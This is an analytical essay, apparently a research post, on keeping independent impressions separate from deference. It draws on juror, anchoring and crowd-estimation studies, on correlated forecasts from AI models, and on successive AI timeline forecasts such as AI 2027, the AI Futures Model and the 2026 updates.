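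Suppose there are twelve arguments about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2035, six on each side, and each doubles or halves the odds. Someone whose friends expect it soon hears all six arguments in favour and two against. Starting from even odds, they reach 2⁶/2² = 16 to 1, or 94%. Someone with sceptical friends hears the reverse and ends up at 6%. Their impressions differ because of what their friends believe, even though neither has deferred to anybody and both may have judged every argument they heard correctly. Both could improve their impressions by looking for the four arguments they missed.

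Another commenter pointed out that people can be biased *against* a source too. If AI safety researchers don't take a critic seriously, they may react to the critic's doubts by becoming more confident. They may also ignore whole fields that have few links to their own, such as cognitive science or the history of technology. An impression formed this way isn't independent, because the researcher treats the fact that a particular person holds a view as evidence against it.

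Colleagues also influence which questions a researcher asks. A researcher who spends a year estimating when AI will reach human level has already accepted that "human level" is a useful milestone. Someone who started by asking which jobs AI will do badly for longest might have reached a different view of the subject. Labelling the final credence can't reveal this influence, because researchers don't form credences on questions they never considered.

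Finally, people forget where they got their beliefs. Hanson's 2009 question about a half-remembered encyclopedia entry was partly about this. A commenter on Clarke's post said that keeping an impression apart from an all-things-considered estimate is often confusing, and that the two "bleed into each other over time". Another commenter remembered asking people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain milestone soon. They said smart people they trusted expected it, and a couple of those people traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but more than a dozen apparent opinions had come largely from his.

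### Jurors who cannot unhear evidence

When jurors hear something they shouldn't have, such as an old conviction, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction to disregard it didn't effectively remove its influence. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

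Whether people disregard information seems to depend on the reason they are given for disregarding it. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe an earlier experiment in which some mock jurors heard that a wiretap was inadmissible because the police had obtained it illegally, while others heard that it was unreliable. More jurors voted guilty in the first group, who had no reason to think the recording was wrong. Some of them may have been able to ignore it but chosen not to.

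Sandberg and colleagues tested four ways of helping jurors. They had 322 people read about a fatal shooting in a bar and varied whether the participants

- read a defence lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had mentioned the old conviction because its case was weak,
- read the judge's explanation of why old convictions are less relevant,
- promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, or
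- gave advice to future jurors about how to do so.

Only the combination of all four measures made a significant difference, raising the chance of a "not guilty" vote from 48% to 60%. In a follow-up with 624 people, the odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the judge's instruction alone as with the instruction and all four measures. That result was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test.

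The follow-up is also poor evidence about whether people can disregard information, because hearing about the old conviction had no significant effect on verdicts, so there was little influence to remove. Jurors given all four measures convicted slightly less often than jurors who never heard about the conviction. The measures may have made jurors generally more reluctant to convict. This is plausible because one of the measures was a lawyer calling the case weak.

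Researchers have an advantage over jurors because they usually want to set their colleagues' views aside, and nobody's freedom depends on the answer. But like the jurors told to ignore the illegal wiretap, they are trying to ignore what they consider good evidence. They do so only to avoid counting their colleagues' opinions twice.

### Anchors and advice

A number can influence people's estimates even when they know it is meaningless, an effect called *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

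Expertise protects an impression from other people's views less than experts tend to think. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a real house after seeing either a high or a low asking price. The gap between their valuations was 41% as large as the gap between the asking prices. For business students with no property experience, it was 48%. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while the agents denied it.

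Other people's guesses can mislead in the same way. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment at a university open day in which visitors guessed the number of sweets in a jar. The jar held 752, and the median guess among visitors given no hints was 751. When visitors first heard an earlier guess or the average so far, the median rose to between 882 and 1,109, 17% to 47% too high.

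Research on advice-taking seems to point the other way. Experiments have mostly found that people give advice too little weight, according to the review quoted in the debate over Lewis's essay. In one experiment of this type, described in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) had 59 people answer factual questions, then revise their answers after seeing someone else's answer and confidence.

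Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose Dana's own reasoning gives 80%, and an equally good judge says 40%. Dana's independent impression should stay at 80%, and on Lewis's view her all-things-considered credence should be 60%. If she can't help moving 30% of the way towards the other judge's figure, she ends up at 68%, which is too low for her impression and too high for her all-things-considered credence. If she then mistakes the 68% for her impression and averages it with the 40%, she gets 54%, which gives the other judge's opinion 65% of the weight instead of 50%.

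### Estimates made after seeing other answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into sessions of 12 and asked each session six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat alone, answered every question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's individual answers for the remaining two.

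Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much more alike, but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. It also made the students more confident. The researchers had removed most of the pressure to conform, since the students couldn't see or talk to each other and earned nothing for agreeing.

As with Finney's jar of beans, individuals can become more accurate by adjusting toward each other's estimates even if the group's average doesn't. The squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 60, 100 and 170. If each moves halfway to the average of 110, they say 85, 105 and 140. Their average squared error falls from about 2,167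 to 617, but the average of their estimates is still 110. An outsider who sees only the second set of answers will think the group knows more than it does.

The questions may have made matters worse. A few students gave enormous answers, which often made the averages far too high, and students who moved towards those averages were following the worst guesses. The average first guess for Switzerland's population density, for example, was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184.

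Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that influence sometimes helps. When most first guesses were fairly close together and a few were much higher, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others, because the average then depended less on the extreme guesses. When the first guesses were spread evenly around a centre, groups did better if everyone had an equal say. AI timelines look more like the skewed case, since many forecasts fall within the next decade or two and a few fall centuries from now. But nobody can check whether the extreme forecasts are the wrong ones, as the experimenters could with the guesses.

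None of these experiments closely resembles alignment research. Participants answered questions with known answers, mostly had no special knowledge of the subject, and saw other people's answers minutes before giving their own. An expert with a detailed model may be harder to influence. But alignment researchers have heard the same few forecasters' dates for years, from people whose approval may affect their careers. The experiments show that people often fail to remove an influence they know about, but not how large the remaining influence is in this field.

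### Performing an inside view

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) suspects that many people have no model of their own to keep free of others' views. In *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (live-action role-playing), he contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who he thinks has a working picture of why neural networks succeed or fail, with the median person in machine learning, who adjusts a black box until something works. He thinks people who feel like impostors are usually right that they don't know what they are doing, though most of their colleagues don't either.

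He mainly blames the expectation that qualified people will have models. Someone with a degree has to appear to understand the subject, and only the few who do understand it can tell who is pretending. The pretence makes it hard for people to say that they are still learning, which they would need to do to build a model.

Wentworth warned that his account probably didn't hold in every case. When a commenter asked for his evidence, he said it was mostly an overall impression from years of dealing with people in the field, and also mentioned courses, blog posts and CVs. Another commenter, who had attended a leading professor's group meetings for six months, said the professor was interested in what models could be made to do but not in why, and thought a general theory was too hard to look for. That supports Wentworth's description, but also suggests that someone can do excellent research without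 such a model. Wentworth accepts this where results come quickly enough to show what works, which they often don't in alignment.

He also described how to recognise a real model. Suppose a network stops improving during training. One person might guess that it is stuck in a poor solution, which suggests little beyond restarting from somewhere else. Another might think it is creeping along the bottom of a long, narrow valley, where each step makes little progress. The second explanation predicts the results of several different measurements, and if one prediction is wrong, the person has to rethink the others. Either explanation could still be false, as with Valentine's tests for gears.

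An interviewer could test a timeline the same way. If someone says 2035, the interviewer might ask how the date would change if the supply of AI chips stopped growing in 2028. They can work out an answer if they have a model, but not if they only picked up the date from friends.

But this test measures understanding rather than independence. Someone who has studied Cotra's model for a month could answer the question about chips very well while relying entirely on her assumptions. And a person who has counted how often AI companies miss their release dates has an independent impression, even without a detailed mechanism. Wentworth's charge is therefore a reason to doubt some of the people who named themselves in Clarke's survey, but passing his test wouldn't show that the others had reached their views independently.

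### Partial separation

An impression can be useful without being fully independent. Suppose a well-known forecaster says 80%, and Farid's own reasoning would give 30%. Years of hearing the forecaster have moved his impression to 45%, and he acts on an all-things-considered credence of 60%. A listener who hears only the 60% can't tell whether Farid mostly agrees with the forecaster. A listener who hears the 45% can tell that his reasoning points to a much lower figure than the forecaster's. If the listener also knew that Farid's impression had moved 30% of the way toward the forecaster's figure, they could work out where it started, since 30 + 0.3 × (80 − 30) = 45. In practice nobody knows the size of the drift, but the 45% is still a better guide to Farid's reasoning than the 60%.

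When a question is new, people can avoid the problem by writing down their answers first, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. The experiments that Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed all began this way, which makes it possible to measure how discussion changed the estimates. The first answers should also be private. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that students' first guesses seemed to vary less when the students knew others would see them, perhaps because they were afraid of standing out.

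Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how much independent judgement helps when one of the judges is an AI. They compared two procedures on ten datasets from earlier studies, which included diagnoses by doctors and judgements about fake videos. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

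The table shows how often each procedure gave the right answer when the person and the AI disagreed at first.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Separate second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

The second person gains 0.21 × (71 − 34), or about 7.8 points, when the AI is right, and loses 0.13 × (80 − 47), or about 4.3 points, when it is wrong. The net gain of 3.5 points accounts for most of the improvement. People who saw the advice mainly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was correct.

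Some of the separate procedure's benefit comes from using a second person, which it did in 22% to 49% of cases, rather than from independence. The procedure also fails if people are bad at the task. In a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, it did worse than some versions in which the AI explained its advice. Nobody knows how good the judges of AI timelines are, and few people who work on the subject can still give an answer they formed before hearing anyone else's.

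### Checking a claim oneself

Researchers who have already heard everyone's opinion can still check part of what they believe. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes suspending trust in others and investigating a claim until one can keep up with experts on that narrow point. He says this takes enormously more work than reading both sides of a debate, and that most people have never done it.

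His main example concerns insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria. A respected review of randomised trials had concluded that the nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky helped GiveWell check whether that still applied:

1. He read the review and many of the original studies. In some, staff had visited homes every day or every week to make sure people were using the nets, which charities don't do.
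2. The last trial had ended in 2001, so mosquitoes might since have become resistant to the insecticide. GiveWell looked for newer data on resistance, malaria rates and how people used their nets.
3. Staff watched charities hand out nets and visited homes, where they saw that many older nets had large holes.
4. Some experts said malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets. In at least one case, the "data" on malaria were estimates that assumed the nets worked.

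He ended up with more doubts but roughly the original conclusion, and called this one of the cases where he learned the least. The fourth step is the most relevant here, because a researcher who had only read the experts' arguments could have formed an impression that seemed independent from figures that already contained the conclusion.

Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some kind, so he uses his own investigations partly to decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject closely, looks for people who reason well about that part, and gives weight to their views on the rest. He admits this can go wrong, because an outsider may misunderstand the part they study, and someone who knows the subject very well may not have looked at that part.

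A researcher forecasting a timeline might check one premise, such as how fast training compute has grown, and defer on the others. The forecast would still depend heavily on other people, but the researcher could say which part didn't. One reader of Karnofsky's essay worried that people would claim to have done a minimal-trust investigation after merely looking up an article's citations, and preferred that they state how many hours they had spent. Stating the hours would also make it harder to keep up the kind of pretence Wentworth describes.

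### When everyone asks the same assistants

Many people now consult AI models before they form a view, and asking several models doesn't add as much independence as it seems to. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

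If *k* forecasts have errors of similar size and a correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. For the three models this gives

3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2,

compared with about 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely errs in the same direction. Newer models show a similar pattern. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Good forecasters should often agree about which team is stronger, but averaging the seven improved accuracy only slightly.

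Using similar models doesn't necessarily make people's views similar. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but both could have been moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on AI, so it provides little evidence about forecasters in 2026.

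There is more evidence from writing. Research summarised in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but also more like one another. This similarity may depend on how people use the models. In a small experiment reported in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), people's story ideas didn't become more alike when the AI suggestions came from deliberately varied characters.

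An AI assistant can affect people's forecasts by choosing which arguments they see. If a hundred researchers ask similar models for the best arguments about AI timelines, they may all get much the same ones. Each could then assess those arguments carefully, defer to nobody, and honestly report an independent impression that matches the other ninety-nine. A second model would often give the same arguments, so a researcher who wants different ones would do better to write down their own arguments first, or to ask someone who disagrees.

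## Forecasts that publish both a model result and an overall view, 2025 to 2026

Forecasters can also keep their reasoning separate from their overall judgement by turning the reasoning into a model. Readers can then compare the model's forecast with its author's overall view. The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, publishes both for AI timelines and has revised them several times since 2025.

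The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year (the *mode*), though many readers took it as the date the group expected. The authors' medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were later. If someone gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

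### titotal's critique of the first model

The scenario came with a model of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. One version extended the trend in METR's *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that the AI completes at a set success rate, such as 80%.

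The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, while on the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes less time than the last. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about the superexponential curve. titotal argued that this curve fitted the past data badly and would predict a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start.

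To illustrate the second complaint, suppose the horizon is 15 minutes, the next doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. Reaching that takes a little over nine doublings, or 47 months at a steady pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 31 months, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Starting from a horizon of one second, which is 900 times shorter, would delay the superhuman coder by 49 months at the steady pace but by only 12 months at the accelerating one.

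Kokotajlo's group had a theoretical reason for the accelerating curve. If AIs eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, the horizon has to become infinite at some point. But this argument doesn't show when the curve starts to bend or how sharply.

The group replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build something better. They first said titotal's critique wouldn't move their median much, but later edited the reply to say it might. They had already defended using intuition in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which covers what happens after superhuman coders arrive, because they thought the evidence was too thin to extrapolate from conclusively. Someone who had read a draft of the critique saw nothing wrong with a model that formalises its authors' beliefs, but thought it wouldn't persuade anyone who rejected them.

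The group was right that judgement has to fill gaps in the data, but readers need to know how much it affects the answer. With the other settings at their medians, the accelerating curve gave January 2027 and the steady one September 2028. The choice between them, which the data could hardly settle, moved the forecast by 20 months. The group later found that the model had also ignored diminishing returns to software research, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way.

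### How the December 2025 model works

The group published a new model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It works roughly like this:

1. Extend the trend in time horizons and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.
2. Convert that horizon into *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.
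3. Project how fast effective compute will grow. Shortages of chips, money, staff or energy could slow it, while AI's help with research could speed it up.
4. Decide whether doublings of the horizon get easier as it grows.
5. Run the calculation many times with different settings, to get a range of dates.

Only some of the settings come from data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo wondered whether the first step would require a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those differ by a factor of about 1,200, or about ten doublings. At the recent pace of about four months per doubling, that difference alone would move the date by more than three years.

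Lifland and Kokotajlo each used their own settings in the model, which gave a median of late 2030 for Lifland and late 2029 for Kokotajlo. Their different judgements about the settings therefore put the forecasts about a year apart before either of them adjusted the model's results.

### Two ways to treat a model's answer

Lifland then changed the model's results to get what he called his all-things-considered view:

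| | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence less than a year after the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence less than three years after | 43% | 60% |

He moved the median later mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress more than the model assumed. He made takeoff faster because the model left out AI's effects on hardware design and production.

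Lifland's correction assumes that mistakes in a model usually make its dates too early, though they don't always. He had some experience to support this. The first model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he had said 2030, and by December 2025 he thought his own date looked better. But no superhuman coder existed yet, so he was comparing one forecast with another, and his later forecasts would again support the model.

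Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away conflicted with the model. He had reason to trust his intuition, because he had used it in 2021 to forecast the next five years and thought that forecast had held up well. He still mostly followed the model and lengthened his timelines, since he trusted no other single method more. He kept the model's median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI even by 2050. He called the model "gearsy" and said he disliked the term "inside-viewy", which fits his advice from 2021.

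### A different sense of "all things considered"

In Finney's 2008 discussion and Aird's 2021 advice, the two credences differed mainly in how much weight a person gave to other people's views. Lifland's adjustment mostly accounts for the faults of a model. On a strict reading, his mid-2032 forecast could still be an independent impression, like the researcher's 70% after correcting for past errors.

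The AI Futures Project considered relying on experts, but found nothing close to a consensus and thought most experts hadn't studied the question much. It therefore thought it was important to form its own forecast. Other people's opinions still had some influence, and Kokotajlo also took private information into account, but neither he nor Lifland averaged their dates with those of people who disagreed.

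A policymaker who assumes that an "all-things-considered" forecast already allows for the sceptics' views will give those views too little weight. Someone combining several forecasters' views can use Lifland's forecast of mid 2032 with less risk of double counting than they would expect from the label.

### Three methods that agreed

The dates moved earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. It also clarified that these dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which earlier updates had been vague about.

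By then they considered time horizons a poor basis for the forecast, partly because people disagreed so much about the curve's shape, which titotal had criticized. They added two other methods that extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, respectively.

In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

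All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and became somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the settings for every method, and they knew which dates they had published before. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own values for uplift. The three methods also shared assumptions about how fast computing power and research would grow.

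Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who both thought the doubling was slower. With three and a half months, the simple calculation gives November 2027, so the deference delayed the result by about six months. If Kokotajlo's uplift forecast is close to Lifland's, that is partly because he deferred to Lifland.

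Readers can adjust for Kokotajlo's deference because he said whom he was deferring to, but they can't adjust for the possible unconscious bias. If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.7, the methods together would be equivalent to only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent methods, by the formula for averaging correlated forecasts.

Other forecasters describe their own views by comparing them with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had placed their own views between the two, but after looking at the numbers more carefully, found they were close to Lifland's on both main milestones. The commenter also said their views weren't very stable.

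### The November 2026 update

In early November, less than three months after the methods agreed, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

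All the update's authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Such a researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

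A credence of 4% is odds of 1 to 24, so someone who fully trusted Kokotajlo's version of the model would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 24 to think a speed-up of 1.7 more likely than not. If METR's estimate were five times as probable given a speed-up that large as given a smaller one, the credence would rise only to 17%. The group therefore either treated the report as very strong evidence or was far from fully trusting the model. Because of Anthropic's redactions, treating the report as very strong evidence meant deferring to METR.

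Lifland and colleagues also reran the old model and kept only the simulations in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. This result assumes that the model was sound and that reality matched its most extreme settings. They also considered simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028, and they were still looking for what had gone wrong with the model.

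The update also weakens Lifland's case for his first adjustment, the correction for unknown mistakes. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, a superhuman coder would have arrived by then too. The first model's forecast of December 2028 for the coder would then be closer to the truth than his 2030, and the adjustment would have made the forecast worse. But this argument relies on another forecast, so it is no more conclusive than his earlier comparison.

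Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have updated too quickly. Tadepalli had written a largely supportive explainer of METR's report, but came to doubt it for three main reasons:

- Anthropic may have increased the computing power its researchers use for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, it could speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even without any extra help from AI.
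- Some explanations of the speed-up, including Tadepalli's own, used informal staff polls in which the reported uplift reached 12. Even an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies an uplift of about 1.3.
- Automating AI research might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in other fields, where data can be harder to collect.

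The third reason weakens the larger claim about white-collar work but doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. The first two reasons affect both forecasts, and outsiders can't settle them without the redacted evidence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the changes were in the right direction but should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. Those statements deserved some weight because the people making them had the best access, though there was also some reason to wait for METR, since AI companies can benefit from exaggerating their progress.

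That access is rare, and the people who interpret the evidence often work together. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR, though not on this report, and thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Tadepalli's critique also uses Greenblatt's model. A reader who treated all these pieces as independent opinions would count Greenblatt's work several times.

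### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor reached a very different forecast by comparing AI with a reference class of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. Their term "normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity.

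The comparison with electricity is strongest for the use of AI by ordinary businesses, which still have to test products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. It is weaker for AI research, because electricity couldn't be used to design better electricity, and a company that automates its own laboratory doesn't have to wait for customers to reorganise. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Hanson's growth modes in 2008.

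In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* on what they agreed about. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds *strong AGI*, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. They think strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

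The two camps still disagree about how likely strong AGI is in the near future. Suppose both give an 80% chance of economic upheaval by 2035 if strong AGI arrives before then, and 5% if it doesn't. Someone who gives strong AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 will put the overall chance of upheaval at 57.5%, while someone who gives it a 10% chance will put it at 12.5%. Averaging those two figures would hide that the two people disagree only about the chance of strong AGI.

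Evidence since then gives both sides some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI's abilities have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and that *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the August update raised this to 70–90%. But Todd also says AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks. This is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, though *AI 2027* also placed most of the upheaval later.

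### Which crowd to follow

A person who decides to defer on timelines still has to decide whom to defer to, and the candidates' dates are decades apart. They were also answering different questions:

| Group | Milestone | Median or typical date |
|---|---|---|
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every possible task | 2047 |
| The same academics | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
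| Metaculus and Manifold forecasters, late 2025 | Human-level AI, under several definitions | 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2025 | Human-level AI, loosely defined | 2027 or 2028 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2047 |

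The academics' two answers are nearly 70 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Small changes in wording evidently had a large effect, which suggests that many of the academics had no settled view to defer to.

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Its milestone is demanding because a single difficult occupation can delay it, which pushes the dates later. But the dates also assume that the milestone will be reached this century, which pulls them earlier. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't be, their unconditional median is later than the date they gave.

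But definitions alone can't explain the gap. The AI Futures Project's milestone for white-collar work requires AI at least as good as top experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. "Virtually all" is more lenient than "every", but top experts are a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the group still gave the milestone a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, but the report would have to change the panel's views enormously to close a two-decade gap.

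The panel's "experts" also come from several groups. Its first waves included 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, computer scientists, and people from AI companies. Someone who wants to know how soon a lab can automate research might give the economists little weight, but economists may be better than engineers at judging how quickly businesses will use the result.

Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, describe an error in how the institute reported one question. The institute had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that each of several scenarios had come closest to what happened, but it reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A panelist might think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and still expect hardly any panelists to choose that scenario. titotal explained the error,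 and the institute corrected its report. Anyone who deferred to the original figures would have adopted credences that the panelists never stated.

One way to choose is to compare track records. Todd, who is on the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median guess was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

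This is a good reason to give the panel's distant dates less weight than its members' credentials suggest. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range geopolitical questions, and here they did badly even over short periods. But Todd scored published forecasts, so his results don't show whose independent impressions were best. His results also come mostly from measures of ability and revenue that rose together.

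Suppose a reader starts out trusting the developers and the superforecasters equally. Then four things happen that the developers had each given a 60% chance and the superforecasters 10%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the developers by 6⁴, or about 1,300 to 1, and the reader could ignore the superforecasters. If all four happened because of one unexpectedly fast trend, they would count as little more than one result and favour the developers by about 6 to 1. The reader would then give the developers' view about 86% of the weight, and the superforecasters' 14% would still matter for a date as far away as 2047.
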